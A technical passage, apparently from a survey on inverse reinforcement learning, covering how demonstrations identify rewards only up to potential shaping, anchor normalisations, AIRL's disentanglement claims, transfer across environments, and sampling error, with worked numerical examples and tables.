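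$$\hat L^{\mathrm{MM}}(\beta\log\pi)=-\hat{\mathbb{E}}\Big[\sum_t\beta\log\pi_t(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]=\beta\hat L(\pi).$$

Min-max learning over $\beta\log\mathcal{P}$ is therefore the same problem as maximum likelihood over $\mathcal{P}$. This holds for any finite set of demonstrations, even with random transitions, because all states have the same value under these rewards, so no transition can lead to a better state.

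The effect appears in the earlier log of ten one-step trajectories, seven starting in $x$ and three in $y$. With rewards $(\theta_x,\theta_y)$ for action $a$ and zero for $b$, the min-max loss gave $a$ a probability of 0.8 in $x$ and 0.4 in $y$, although its recorded frequencies were 4/7 and 2/3. With log-policy rewards, the same loss matches those frequencies. Both families have two free parameters and contain the same policies. They differ only in what they hold fixed, which is the reward for $b$ in the first and the value of each state in the second.

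The set of log-policy rewards isn't convex, because exponentiating the average of two different log-policies gives values that sum to less than 1. This isn't a problem for a table of softmax scores, since the cloning loss is convex in the scores.

A log-policy reward is useful for some predictions. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that it gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, as long as the transition probabilities stay the same. It also predicts how the agent would adapt if an action became unavailable. Suppose the demonstrator with reward $(0,2)$ can no longer play $a$ in $y$. Replanning with the log-policy reward lowers the probability of $a$ at the first step from 0.672 to 0.414, exactly as replanning with the true reward does. Anyone who has cloned the policy and knows the transitions can make this calculation, using the logarithm of the cloned policy as the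 reward. These predictions fail when the transitions change, as in the earlier example where the two actions swap effects.

### Counting parameters against choices

The running example has three independent choice probabilities: $p_1$ for choosing $a$ at the first step, and $p_x$ and $p_y$ for choosing $a$ in $x$ and $y$ at the second. Giving each available choice its own reward takes six parameters, two for each of the three decisions. The three extra parameters correspond to the three state values, which the learner can set freely. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives the general count for a policy that does not change over time. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ rewards but only $n(k-1)$ independent probabilities, so behaviour leaves $n$ parameters undetermined.

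The usual family $(\theta_x,\theta_y)$ has two parameters, one fewer than the number of probabilities, so it must impose a constraint on behaviour. Substituting $V_2(x)=-\log(1-p_x)$ and the same expression for $y$ into the soft Bellman equations, with $\beta=1$, gives

$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}=\frac12\log\frac{1-p_x}{1-p_y}.$$

The second-step choices therefore determine the first-step choice. The demonstrator with $p_1=0.5$, $p_x=0.328$ and $p_y=0.982$ violates this constraint, because those second-step choices imply $p_1=0.859$. A third parameter, a reward $\kappa$ for playing $a$ at the first step, adds $\kappa$ to the right-hand side and removes the constraint. The family can then reproduce any full-support policy, so fitting it by maximum likelihood is again the same as cloning.

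The table below shows what several reward families predict for this demonstrator with unlimited data. The likelihood and min-max losses agree in every row, so the differences come only from the choice of family.

| Reward family | Parameters | $p_1$ | $p_x$ | $p_y$ | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the second-step state, whatever the action | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.467 |
| One reward for $a$ at the second step, in either state | 1 | 0.5 | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.248 |
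| $(\theta_x,\theta_y)$ | 2 | 0.672 | 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.133 |
| $(\theta_x,\theta_y,\kappa)$ | 3 | 0.5 | 0.328 | 0.982 | 0 |
| Log-policy rewards | 3 | 0.5 | 0.328 | 0.982 | 0 |

The first row shows that counting parameters isn't enough. Its two parameters affect behaviour only through their difference, which can change $p_1$ but neither of the other probabilities.

The last two families fit the demonstrations perfectly but make different predictions. The three-parameter fit, $\kappa=-1.81$ and $\theta=(-0.72,4.00)$, describes a demonstrator who values reaching $y$ but dislikes playing $a$. If the first-step actions swap effects, this reward predicts $a$ with probability 0.026, since $a$ is still disliked and is now less likely to reach $y$. The log-policy reward still predicts $a$ with probability 0.5. No loss computed from the original demonstrations can distinguish between these two predictions.

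### What each family requires of the fitted policy

The conditions below are for the population loss at a minimum in the interior of the family.

| Family | What the learner matches | What it cannot reproduce | Convex in the parameters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-policy table | Action probabilities in every visited state | Actions with probability zero | Yes, in softmax scores |
| Linear features | Feature expectations | Policies whose log-policy reward is not a feature reward plus shaping | Yes |
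| Free reward for each state | Expected visits to each state | Preferences between actions with the same effects | Yes |
| Linear or state-only, plus shaping | The same as without shaping | The same as without shaping | Yes, but flat along the shaping directions |
| Neural network | Expected gradients of the reward | Depends on the architecture | No |

When the reward is linear in the features, only the min-max loss is guaranteed to stay convex on a finite log with random transitions. Matching feature expectations is a stronger condition when the features are more numerous and detailed. For example, in the table of predictions above, the learner with a single reward for $a$ matches the total number of times the demonstrator plays $a$ at the second step, regardless of where this happens.

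State-only rewards exclude more than they might seem to. If two commands move a robot to the same positions with the same probabilities, the agent must use them equally often, even if one is jerky and the demonstrator avoids it. More generally, Cao and colleagues' formula for the rewards behind a policy implies that a state-only reward can explain a stationary policy in a discounted problem only if some function $v$ of the state satisfies

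$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)}=\gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[v(s')\mid s,a\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[v(s')\mid s,b\big]\Big)$$

for every state and pair of actions. In a grid with 25 cells and five actions, this amounts to 100 independent equations in 25 unknowns, so most policies have no solution.

Giving each state its own reward can also make the choice of loss irrelevant. In the earlier A–B example, where only $C$ had a reward, maximum likelihood and the forward KL between state visits gave different values of $\theta$. If every state has a free reward, maximum likelihood matches the visits to all of them, and every f-divergence between state distributions is then zero at the same policy. (In that example the match is exact only in the limit, as the reward in the unvisited state $D$ falls without bound.) With a smaller family, the two kinds of loss impose different conditions. The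 gradient in *f-IRL* vanishes when

$$\operatorname{Cov}\Big(\sum_t h_f\big(w(s_t)\big),\;\sum_t\nabla r^\theta(s_t)\Big)=0,\qquad h_f(u)=f(u)-u f'(u),$$

where $w$ is again the ratio of the demonstrator's state frequency to the learner's, and the covariance is over the learner's trajectories. The learner can satisfy this without matching any particular visit count.

### Adding a shaping term

Potential shaping leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged, so adding a shaping term to a reward family doesn't let it explain any new behaviour. AIRL needs the term so that its discriminator can reproduce the demonstrator's log-policy, which a state-only reward usually cannot do alone. *f-IRL* doesn't need a shaping network because its loss uses the policy that the reward induces.

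The form of the shaping term matters on a finite log. A learner can use the next state that actually occurred, as in $h_{t+1}(s_{t+1})-h_t(s_t)$, or replace $h_{t+1}(s_{t+1})$ with its expected value given the state and action. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that next-state rewards add no generality to the planning problem, because only their expectation affects planning. But the min-max loss also contains the recorded return. With the actual next state, the shaping terms cancel along every trajectory, so the loss doesn't change if the start is fixed. With the expected value, they cancel only on average, which is why the min-max loss could fall without limit in the earlier example. Unrestricted next-state rewards would bring the problem back, because the learner could reward $b$ for landing in $y$ and penalise it equally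 for landing in $x$.

### Neural networks

A neural-network reward replaces fixed features with the gradient $\nabla r^\theta$, which changes as the network learns. Matching expected gradients is a weaker guarantee than matching feature expectations, because it concerns only small changes to the current network. For example, the reward for the single choice in $y$ can be written as a product of two weights, $\theta_y=uv$, as in a network with one linear hidden unit. At $u=v=0$ the reward's gradient is zero, so the expected gradients match even though the learner plays $a$ half the time and the demonstrator plays it with probability 0.881. The loss is also not convex in the weights, since $(1,2)$ and $(-1,-2)$ both give the correct reward and a loss of 0.365, while their midpoint $(0,0)$ gives 0.693.

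A large enough network that takes the state and action as inputs can approximate a free table, and then only the way it generalises between similar inputs can keep reward learning from reducing to behavioural cloning. A network that takes only the state has the same limitations as the state-only table, however large it is.

### Few switches or few features

Letting the reward change over time makes the free family even larger. For a 5 by 5 grid with five actions and 50 steps, a separate reward at each step has 6,250 parameters, and a policy has 5,000 independent choice probabilities. A reward that is the same at every step has only 125 parameters, so it excludes most policies. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) looks for restrictions between these two by choosing the simplest reward that explains the policy exactly.

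The first measure of simplicity is the number of times the reward switches. Minimising the number of nonzero changes is usually computationally hard, but here a greedy algorithm finds the exact minimum. It starts at the last step and finds the longest final stretch that one constant reward can explain, which only requires solving linear equations. It then repeats this from the start of that stretch, working backward until it reaches the first step.

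The algorithm relies on the fact that the state values at the end of a stretch don't affect whether a reward that is constant over time can explain the stretch. The published proof has a gap, because it adjusts the reward only at the last step, so the reward is no longer constant. The result still holds, because if the end values change by $c(s)$, the learner can add $c(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[c(s')\mid s,a]$ to the reward at every step, which keeps the reward constant and leaves the policy unchanged.

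In tests on ten random rewards with five switches each, the algorithm found every switch when it had the exact policy. With recorded trajectories instead, it found an average of 1.1 switches from 200,000 trajectories, 3.5 from a million and all five from eight million. It tends to find too few switches when data is limited because, to allow for sampling error, it accepts any reward consistent with a confidence range around the observed frequencies. A restriction on switches alone therefore helps little with a typical set of demonstrations, because the learner still has to estimate thousands of action probabilities.

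Under Shehab and colleagues' second restriction, the rewards at all steps are combinations of a few unspecified features. If the rewards form a matrix with one column per step, the number of features needed is the matrix's rank. Minimising rank is hard, so they minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values, which is convex and tends to produce low rank.

The experiment tested how well the learned rewards transfer to new grids. The true reward had two features, a home cell and a water cell, with weights that drifted over time. Each method learned a reward from the exact policy in an open grid, then used it to plan in two other grids, one with barriers and one with cells that tend to trap the agent. The table gives the log-likelihood of trajectories from an agent with the true reward, where higher is better.

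| Policy | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| Planned with the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Planned with the low-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Planned with a reward whose weights follow a random walk | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Planned with a constant reward on the true features | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Copied from the open grid | −1.285 | −1.302 |

The low-rank reward came close to the true one in both grids. The constant reward had the correct features, but it did worse than copying the old policy in both grids because it could not represent the drift. A learned reward from a poorly chosen family can therefore transfer worse than a cloned policy. The test favours the low-rank method, since the true reward had exactly the structure that the method is designed to find.

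### Reward classes against policy classes

Instead of restricting the reward, a learner can restrict the policy, for example to a log-linear class, where the probability of an action is proportional to $\exp(w\cdot\psi(s,a))$ for known features $\psi$. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compare the two approaches when transitions are deterministic and the class contains the demonstrator's policy. With $d$ parameters, both estimate the distribution over trajectories with error of order $d/n$. Using the environment does not by itself give reward learning a statistical advantage, so the better choice is the class that describes the demonstrator with fewer parameters.

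A low-dimensional reward does better when the demonstrator has simple goals in a complicated environment. In the 5 by 5 grid, constant rewards for the home and water cells need two parameters, but the resulting action probabilities depend on the agent's position, the barriers and the time left. A log-linear policy with two parameters could represent these probabilities only if its features already encoded the results of planning.

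A policy class does better than a reward family when the demonstrator follows a simple habit that no reward in the family explains. Suppose someone in the running example plays $a$ with probability 0.8 at every decision. A log-linear policy with one parameter fits this exactly. No reward in the family $(\theta_x,\theta_y)$ does, because playing $a$ with the same probability in $x$ and $y$ would make both states equally valuable and force $p_1=0.5$. The learner could switch to the log-policy rewards of the one-parameter class, but by the equivalence theorem that would be cloning with the same policy class.

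Reward learning has another advantage if the aim is a high return. Suppose the true reward belongs to a convex, compact family $\mathcal{R}$, and the learner minimises the worst-case return gap on the log, minus $\beta$ times its entropy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that its return falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

$$\beta\Delta_H+2\Delta_n(\mathcal{R}),$$

where $\Delta_H$ is the largest possible difference in entropy between two policies and $\Delta_n(\mathcal{R})$ is the largest sampling error in the demonstrator's return over all rewards in the family. The bound holds even if no reward in the family reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour. A larger family is more likely to contain the true reward, but it also raises $\Delta_n(\mathcal{R})$. Cloning has no comparable protection. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite a 2025 result by Simchowitz and co-authors that, with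 continuous actions, a broad class of cloning methods can suffer errors that grow exponentially with the horizon in the worst case.

Economists face the same choice between structural models, which estimate preferences, and reduced-form models, which summarise behaviour. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark's tax on new cars, which has long been among the highest in the world, with little variation, so a reduced-form model would have to predict drivers' response to a lower tax from almost no data. Gillingham and co-authors (2022) instead estimated consumers' preferences for owning and trading cars, then simulated other taxes. Their model predicts that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel would benefit most Danes, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. This prediction depends on a reward family in which price has a stable effect on choices. A reward family with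 a separate parameter for each recorded situation could fit the Danish data at least as well, but it would not assign a value to buying a car at a price that nobody had paid.

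## Rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well

Many different rewards fit the same behaviour exactly, but they can predict different behaviour when the environment changes. Fitting the data is therefore not enough to predict the effects of an untried tax.

### The full set of rewards behind one policy

Start with a reward $r$ and its soft-optimal policy. Choose any function $\psi_t(s)$ of the state at each step, with $\psi_{T+1}=0$, and define the shaped reward

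$$r'_t(s,a)=r_t(s,a)+\psi_t(s)-\mathbb{E}\big[\psi_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\mid s_t=s,a_t=a\big].$$

Suppose the new soft values at step $t+1$ are $V_{t+1}+\psi_{t+1}$. This is true for $t=T$ because both terms are zero. The soft Bellman equations then give $Q'_t(s,a)=Q_t(s,a)+\psi_t(s)$. This shifts every action in a state by the same amount, so the softmax probabilities stay the same and the value of the state changes by $\psi_t(s)$. Repeating the argument back to the first step shows that $r$ and $r'$ have the same policy.

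The converse is also short. If $r$ and $r'$ have the same soft-optimal policy $\pi$, then taking logarithms of the softmax gives

$$\beta\log\pi_t(a\mid s)=r_t(s,a)+\mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}\mid s,a]-V_t(s)=r'_t(s,a)+\mathbb{E}[V'_{t+1}\mid s,a]-V'_t(s).$$

Rearranging shows that $r'$ is $r$ plus a shaping term with $\psi=V'-V$. Soft-optimal behaviour therefore determines the reward only up to potential shaping. Magnac and Thesmar proved this for the economists' model in 2002, Cao and colleagues for discounted entropy-regularised problems, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour for infinite state and action spaces. In states that the demonstrator can never reach, the reward can take any value.

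The same equation gives every reward in the set. For any value function $v$, the only reward with this value function and policy $\pi$ is $\beta\log\pi_t(a\mid s)+v_t(s)-\mathbb{E}[v_{t+1}\mid s,a]$. The log-policy reward is the case $v=0$. Demonstrations from a single environment contain no information about which $v$ is right. If $\beta$ is unknown, they also don't determine the reward's scale, since $\theta=(0,4)$ with $\beta=2$ produces the same behaviour as $\theta=(0,2)$ with $\beta=1$.

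A loss that depends on the reward only through the policy has the same value for all of these rewards. This holds for the likelihood loss on any log, and for every divergence between behaviours. For the population min-max loss, shaping adds $\mathbb{E}[\psi_1(s_1)]$ to both the best achievable return and the demonstrator's return, so their difference stays the same. The empirical min-max loss can differ between these rewards when transitions are random, but only because of sampling noise.

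### Flat directions in a linear family

A linear family usually contains only part of this set, and its parameters may be fully determined. The Hessian of the min-max loss, the matrix of its second derivatives, settles the question. Recall that $Q^\phi_t$ and $V^\phi_t$ are the features an agent expects to collect after choosing an action and before choosing it. With $A^\phi_t=Q^\phi_t(s_t,a_t)-V^\phi_t(s_t)$ for the difference, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that

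$$H(\theta)=\frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi^\theta}\Big[\sum_t A^\phi_t\,(A^\phi_t)^\top\Big].$$

The curvature along a direction $\xi$ is $\xi^\top H\xi$, an average of the squares $(\xi\cdot A^\phi_t)^2$. It is zero only if the reward $\xi\cdot\phi$ makes all actions in each reachable state equally good, counting their later consequences. Such a reward is a shaping term, so the directions that behaviour leaves undetermined are the kernel of $H$, the directions it maps to zero.

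This kernel is the same at every $\theta$, because all soft-optimal policies reach the same states and give every action positive probability. $H$ doesn't depend on the demonstrations, so a researcher who knows the dynamics can compute $H$ at $\theta=0$ and find the undetermined directions before collecting any data.

In the running example with $\theta=(0,2)$ and $\beta=1$, the Hessian for $(\theta_x,\theta_y)$ has eigenvalues 0.048 and 0.138. Both are positive, so behaviour determines the two parameters. With 100 trajectories, however, the maximum likelihood estimate still has a standard error of about 0.46 in the direction of the smaller eigenvalue and 0.27 in the direction of the larger one.

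We now add two parameters, a reward $\kappa$ for playing $a$ at the first step and a bonus $\omega$ for being in $y$ at the second step, whatever the action. Raising $\omega$ by 2 increases the value of $a$ relative to $b$ at the first step by 1, because $a$ always reaches $y$ and $b$ reaches it half the time. Lowering $\kappa$ by 1 cancels this. The four-parameter family therefore has a flat direction, and we cannot tell from any amount of data whether the demonstrator likes $y$ and dislikes playing $a$, or is indifferent to both.

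### When the dynamics change

Suppose $a$ now always leads to $x$ at the first step, and $b$ always leads to $y$. Under the true reward, the first-step action values are $V_2(x)=0.693$ for $a$ and $V_2(y)=2.127$ for $b$. The gap is $-1.434$, so an agent that replans with this reward plays $a$ with probability 0.193. Under the log-policy reward, both second-step states have value zero, so the agent compares only the immediate rewards, $\log 0.672$ and $\log 0.328$, and still plays $a$ with probability 0.672. Its expected true reward is 0.58, compared with 1.42 for the agent that uses the true reward.

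The table adds two more rewards from the same set. One has $\omega=2$ and $\kappa=-1$, and the other averages zero over the two actions in each state. Each pair of numbers gives the rewards for $a$ and $b$.

| Reward | First step | Second step, $x$ | Second step, $y$ | Probability of $a$, old dynamics | Probability of $a$, new dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 0 | 0.672 | 0.193 |
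| Bonus for being in $y$ | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | 4, 2 | 0.672 | 0.012 |
| Zero average | 0.25, −0.25 | 0, 0 | 1, −1 | 0.672 | 0.517 |
| Log-policy | −0.398, −1.115 | −0.693, −0.693 | −0.127, −2.127 | 0.672 | 0.672 |

The expectation inside the shaping term causes the problem, because a reward stored as a function of state and action has the old transition probabilities built into it. If the learner instead stored the shaping as $\psi_t(s_t)-\psi_{t+1}(s_{t+1})$ and evaluated it at the state the agent actually reached, the shaping would adjust to any new dynamics and cause no problem. But demonstrations don't reveal which part of a learned reward is shaping.

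Cao and colleagues relate the problem to the Lucas critique in economics, the argument that decision rules estimated under one government policy will change under another. A log-policy reward is a decision rule written as a reward, so it is also unreliable when conditions change. To predict behaviour under new dynamics or a new discount factor, the learner needs an assumption or data that selects one reward from the set.

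### Knowing the reward for one action

Economists usually assume that they know the reward for one action in each state, the anchor action. If action $b$ has a known reward $g_t(s)$, the softmax equation for $b$ becomes

$$V_t(s)=g_t(s)-\beta\log\pi_t(b\mid s)+\mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}\mid s,b\big].$$

The learner can solve this equation backwards from the last step using only the policy and the transitions, and the procedure above then gives the reward for every other action. If the demonstrator rarely picks an action known to have zero reward, the alternatives must be good, so the value of the state is high. In the running example, the equation correctly gives $V_2(y)=-\log 0.119=2.127$. In Rust's 1987 study of bus maintenance, as Kang describes it, the anchor is engine replacement, whose cost is part of the model's specification.

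Kang calls this assumption a normalisation, not a restriction, because it doesn't limit the preferences the model can represent. The choice of anchor reward doesn't affect how well the model fits the demonstrations, but it does affect predictions under new dynamics. Suppose the demonstrator's real reward is the second row of the table, with a bonus for being in $y$. A learner that assumes $b$ has zero reward will recover the first row, match every choice, and predict $a$ with probability 0.193 under the new dynamics, whereas the demonstrator would choose it with probability 0.012.

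### Knowing an average reward

Sometimes no single action has an obvious reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) generalises the anchor to a reference policy $\mu$ whose average reward in each state is a known function $g$:

$$\sum_a\mu(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)=g(s).$$

Using an anchor action is the special case where $\mu$ always plays that action. If $\mu$ is uniform and $g=0$, the learner gets the third row of the table. That row's prediction is wrong because the true rewards in $y$ average 1, not 0. Setting $g(y)=1$ at the second step would recover the true reward.

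The method, called GenPQR, works in two stages. It first fits a classifier that predicts the demonstrator's action, which gives an estimate of $\log\pi$. It then evaluates $\mu$ as if the reward were $\log\pi-g$, by solving (for $\beta=1$)

$$Q(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)-g(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{a'}\mu(a'\mid s')\,Q(s',a')\;\Big|\;s,a\Big].$$

The normalised reward is $r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\sum_{a'}\mu(a'\mid s)Q(s,a')+g(s)$. The equation for $Q$ is linear, with no maximum or smoothed maximum, so a short series of ordinary regressions can solve it. Each regression predicts the right-hand side, computed from the previous estimate of $Q$ and the recorded next state. Regression estimates an average, so it avoids the variance term that affects squared Bellman errors.

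The error bound requires the demonstrations to contain the actions that $\mu$ plays, and one of its terms grows like $1/\sqrt p$, where $p$ is a lower bound on the demonstrator's true and estimated action probabilities. A nearly deterministic demonstrator is therefore difficult, because the method needs accurate logarithms of very small probabilities.

In simulations with a correct zero-reward anchor, GenPQR had lower error than DeepPQR, an earlier neural-network method that estimates a value function from anchor actions alone. With 200 trajectories and a rarely played anchor, the mean squared error in the reward was 0.91 for GenPQR and 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and an often played anchor, the errors were 0.60 and 0.70. When the number of actions rose to 40, DeepPQR's error exceeded 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5, because DeepPQR had fewer anchor actions to learn from and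 GenPQR used all the transitions.

Another experiment estimated $g$ from data. One sample recorded states and actions without rewards, and another recorded states and outcomes without actions. If the outcomes equal the reward on average and come from people who follow the demonstrator's policy, the average outcome in a state is $g(s)$ for $\mu=\pi$. With 5,000 trajectories in the second sample, the error was 0.210, compared with 0.443 for GenPQR with the anchor. Outcome data are a promising source for the normalisation, since hospitals, for example, may have outcome records for standard care. However, the recorded outcome must be what the decision-maker cares about.

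Van der Laan and colleagues add confidence intervals for normalised rewards and for the returns of policies that nobody has tried, including the policy an agent would adopt with fewer actions available. Flexible estimates of the policy and transitions usually bias the resulting estimates of these quantities, so the estimators include a correction that removes the leading part of the bias. Under regularity conditions, the estimators' error shrinks at the rate $1/\sqrt n$, and no regular estimator has a smaller variance in the limit. The intervals account only for sampling error, with $\gamma$, the entropy weight and the normalisation taken as given, so they can be narrow around the wrong reward if the anchor is wrong.

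*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead selects one reward from the set by least squares and proves finite-sample and minimax guarantees for estimating it. This selection also makes the estimation problem well defined, but the least-squares criterion gives no reason to expect the selected reward to be the demonstrator's.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

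A learner can also restrict the family to rewards that depend only on the state. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) introduced AIRL in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, along with a theorem about such rewards. If the true and learned rewards are both state-only and lead to the same policy, they differ only by a constant when the dynamics meet a certain condition. The learned reward then gives the right policy under any dynamics, and Fu and colleagues call it disentangled.

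The condition, called decomposability, is that a chain of links connects all the states, where two states are linked if some state can reach either of them in one step. The proof is simple when transitions are deterministic. The two rewards differ by a shaping term $\psi(s)-\gamma\psi(s')$, which can't depend on the action because both rewards depend only on the state. All the successors of a state must therefore have the same $\psi$. Linked states then share the same $\psi$, and since the links connect all the states, $\psi$ is constant.

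Without the links, demonstrations can fail to reveal part of the reward. If a chess piece must move to an adjacent square of the other colour at every step, it spends every second step on black whatever it does. A bonus for black squares then has no effect on its behaviour, so demonstrations can't reveal the bonus. Letting the piece stay where it is links the two colours, and demonstrations can then reveal the bonus.

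For random transitions, decomposability isn't enough. Take three states, where in every state action $a$ leads to state 2 and action $b$ leads to state 1 or 3 with equal probability. All three states are linked, but an agent who earns 0, 1 and 2 in states 1, 2 and 3 expects 1 from either action, so it chooses between them with equal probability, as does an agent with no reward anywhere. If $b$ is then changed to always lead to state 3, the first agent will prefer $b$ and the second will still choose at random. The published proof fails here because it requires all successors to have equal $\psi$, when only the expected values have to agree. Kang shows that behaviour determines a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if constant functions are the only $\psi$ for which $\psi(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(s')\mid s,a]$ doesn't depend on the action.

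*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also finds cases where decomposability holds but AIRL fails to recover a disentangled reward. It proposes the condition that $P-I$ has rank one less than the number of states, where $P$ is the transition matrix and $I$ the identity. But the three-state process also meets this condition if $P$ describes movement between states under a policy that gives every action positive probability, as soft-optimal policies do. The rank condition therefore doesn't solve the problem of random transitions.

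Kang's version of the theorem for AIRL assumes state-only rewards, deterministic transitions, linked states that the data cover, and training that reaches the exact equilibrium. The appendix of *f-IRL* applies the original theorem to its state-only rewards and calls decomposability a mild condition. That description is reasonable for simulated robots with deterministic physics, but less so for traffic or medicine.

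Fu and colleagues also prove a converse: if the true reward is state-only, any reward that works under all dynamics must be state-only too. But if people care about their actions, as drivers might if they dislike sharp turns, the true reward depends on actions and still works under all dynamics.

### Demonstrations from several environments

Data from a second environment can replace these assumptions. In the running example, let $D=V_2(y)-V_2(x)$, and let $\kappa$ be the first-step reward for $a$ minus that for $b$. Under the old dynamics, the log-odds of $a$ are $\kappa+D/2=0.717$. Observing the demonstrator under the new dynamics gives a second equation, $\kappa-D=-1.434$. Together, the equations imply $D=1.434$ and $\kappa=0$, so $a$ and $b$ have the same first-step reward, and $y$ is worth 1.434 more than $x$. Only a constant at each step remains undetermined, and it never affects a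 choice.

Cao and colleagues prove the general version for discounted problems. Two environments determine the reward up to a constant if they have no shaping term in common, except where one of the potentials is constant. Two different discount factors can serve the same purpose. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the condition involves $nk$ equations in $2n$ unknowns, so two environments are usually enough when the actions' effects vary enough.

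Environments that are too similar give poor estimates. If the second environment differs from the first only in that $b$ reaches $y$ with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, the two equations differ by $0.1D$, so an error of 0.05 in the difference between the log-odds becomes an error of 0.5 in $D$. With the earlier change, where the equations differ by $1.5D$, the same error in the log-odds difference would cause an error of only about 0.03 in $D$.

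*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) allows for such errors by requiring recovery only within a tolerance. It studies how close to optimal several demonstrators must be under a learned reward to guarantee that policies trained on that reward lose at most $\varepsilon$ across a set of new dynamics. Villin and colleagues choose where to collect the demonstrations. Their method first cycles through the available environments to get a reliable estimate of the reward, then picks environments to reduce the remaining uncertainty. The number of demonstrations it needs grows at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments are available, and in experiments it needed significantly fewer demonstrations.

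A fixed horizon can sometimes replace a second environment if the reward is the same at every step, because an agent with one step left faces a different problem from an agent with ten. Cao and colleagues show that, with deterministic moves and a known final reward, this works if the agent can stay in its starting state, can reach every state within $d$ moves, and acts for at least $d+1$ steps. It doesn't work for the chessboard either, because the colour at each step is fixed in advance.

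### Retraining as a test

A practical check on a learned reward is to discard the policy, change the dynamics and train a new policy on the reward alone. Changing the dynamics is necessary because all four rewards in the table pass a retraining test in the original environment, and would also pass if the experimenter only removed an action. It is useful to compare the new policy with one trained on the true reward and with the old policy copied into the changed environment.

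Fu and colleagues ran such tests in 2017 in random environments with 16 states and 4 actions. With a state-only reward, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant, and a policy retrained on it after the transitions changed performed optimally. With a reward on states and actions, AIRL recovered a shaped advantage, and the retrained policy did only slightly better than random. These environments had random transitions, so recovery can succeed outside the deterministic case when the transitions are varied enough.

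Their best-known test used a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. They learned a reward from an intact ant running forwards. They then shrank and disabled its two front legs and trained a new policy. The scores are averages over five runs.

| What the researchers transferred to the disabled ant | Return |
|---|---|
| True reward | 315.5 |
| AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Whole-trajectory discriminator, state-only reward | −43.4 |
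| Whole-trajectory discriminator, state-action reward | −44.8 |
| GAIL's policy, without retraining | −58.8 |

With AIRL's reward, the ant learned to turn around and crawl on its hind legs, while the alternatives failed to move it forwards. This is good evidence that a learned reward can still work in a changed environment where a copied policy fails. But the return was only 41% of what the true reward achieved, which is well below the "optimal or near-optimal behavior" that the paper describes. The comparison with the whole-trajectory method is also weak evidence about shaping, because that method had already imitated poorly in the original environment.

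In the original HalfCheetah environment, AIRL scored 1,840 with a reward on states and actions but only 892 with a state-only reward, while the demonstrator scored 1,811. A plausible reason for the lower score is that the task penalizes effort, which depends on the robot's actions.

Later tests have varied the demonstrators as well as the dynamics. Ovinnikov and colleagues argue that pooling demonstrations from people with different habits can produce a reward that favours those habits as if they were part of the task. Their method keeps each source separate and penalises rewards whose relation to expert behaviour changes from one source to another. Policies trained on the resulting rewards performed better under perturbed dynamics than policies trained without the penalty. However, if all the demonstrators act in the same environment, comparing them will not reveal a shaping term, because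 it fits each of them equally well.

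## Few demonstrations and families that do not fit

The arguments about shaping assume the demonstrator's exact policy is known. A log of demonstrations provides only an estimate of that policy, and the reward family may contain no reward that reproduces it. More data reduces the sampling error but not the error from using a family that lacks such a reward.

### How fast the sampling error falls

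For linear rewards, let $\Delta$ be the average features in the log minus the demonstrator's true feature expectations. The empirical min-max loss is the population loss minus $\theta\cdot\Delta$. Near its minimiser $\theta^*$, the population loss is roughly quadratic with Hessian $H$, so

$$\hat\theta-\theta^*\approx H^{-1}\Delta,\qquad L^{\mathrm{MM}}(\hat\theta)-L^{\mathrm{MM}}(\theta^*)\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H^{-1}\Delta.$$

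The covariance of $\Delta$ is $\Sigma/n$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of a trajectory's total features. Averaging over logs and dividing by $\beta$ gives the excess KL, which is the forward KL of the fitted policy minus the smallest forward KL in the family:

$$\text{average excess KL}\;\approx\;\frac{d_{\mathrm{eff}}}{2n},\qquad d_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac1\beta\operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma H^{-1}\big).$$

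This $d_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is the effective dimension that separated the min-max loss from the likelihood. If transitions are deterministic and some reward in the family reproduces the demonstrator, then $\Sigma=\beta H$ and $d_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is the number of parameters $d$. With 10 parameters and 1,000 trajectories, the excess KL is $10/2000=0.005$. By Pinsker's inequality, the error in expected return is then at most 5% of the range of returns. With 100 trajectories, the excess KL is 0.05 and the bound is 16%.

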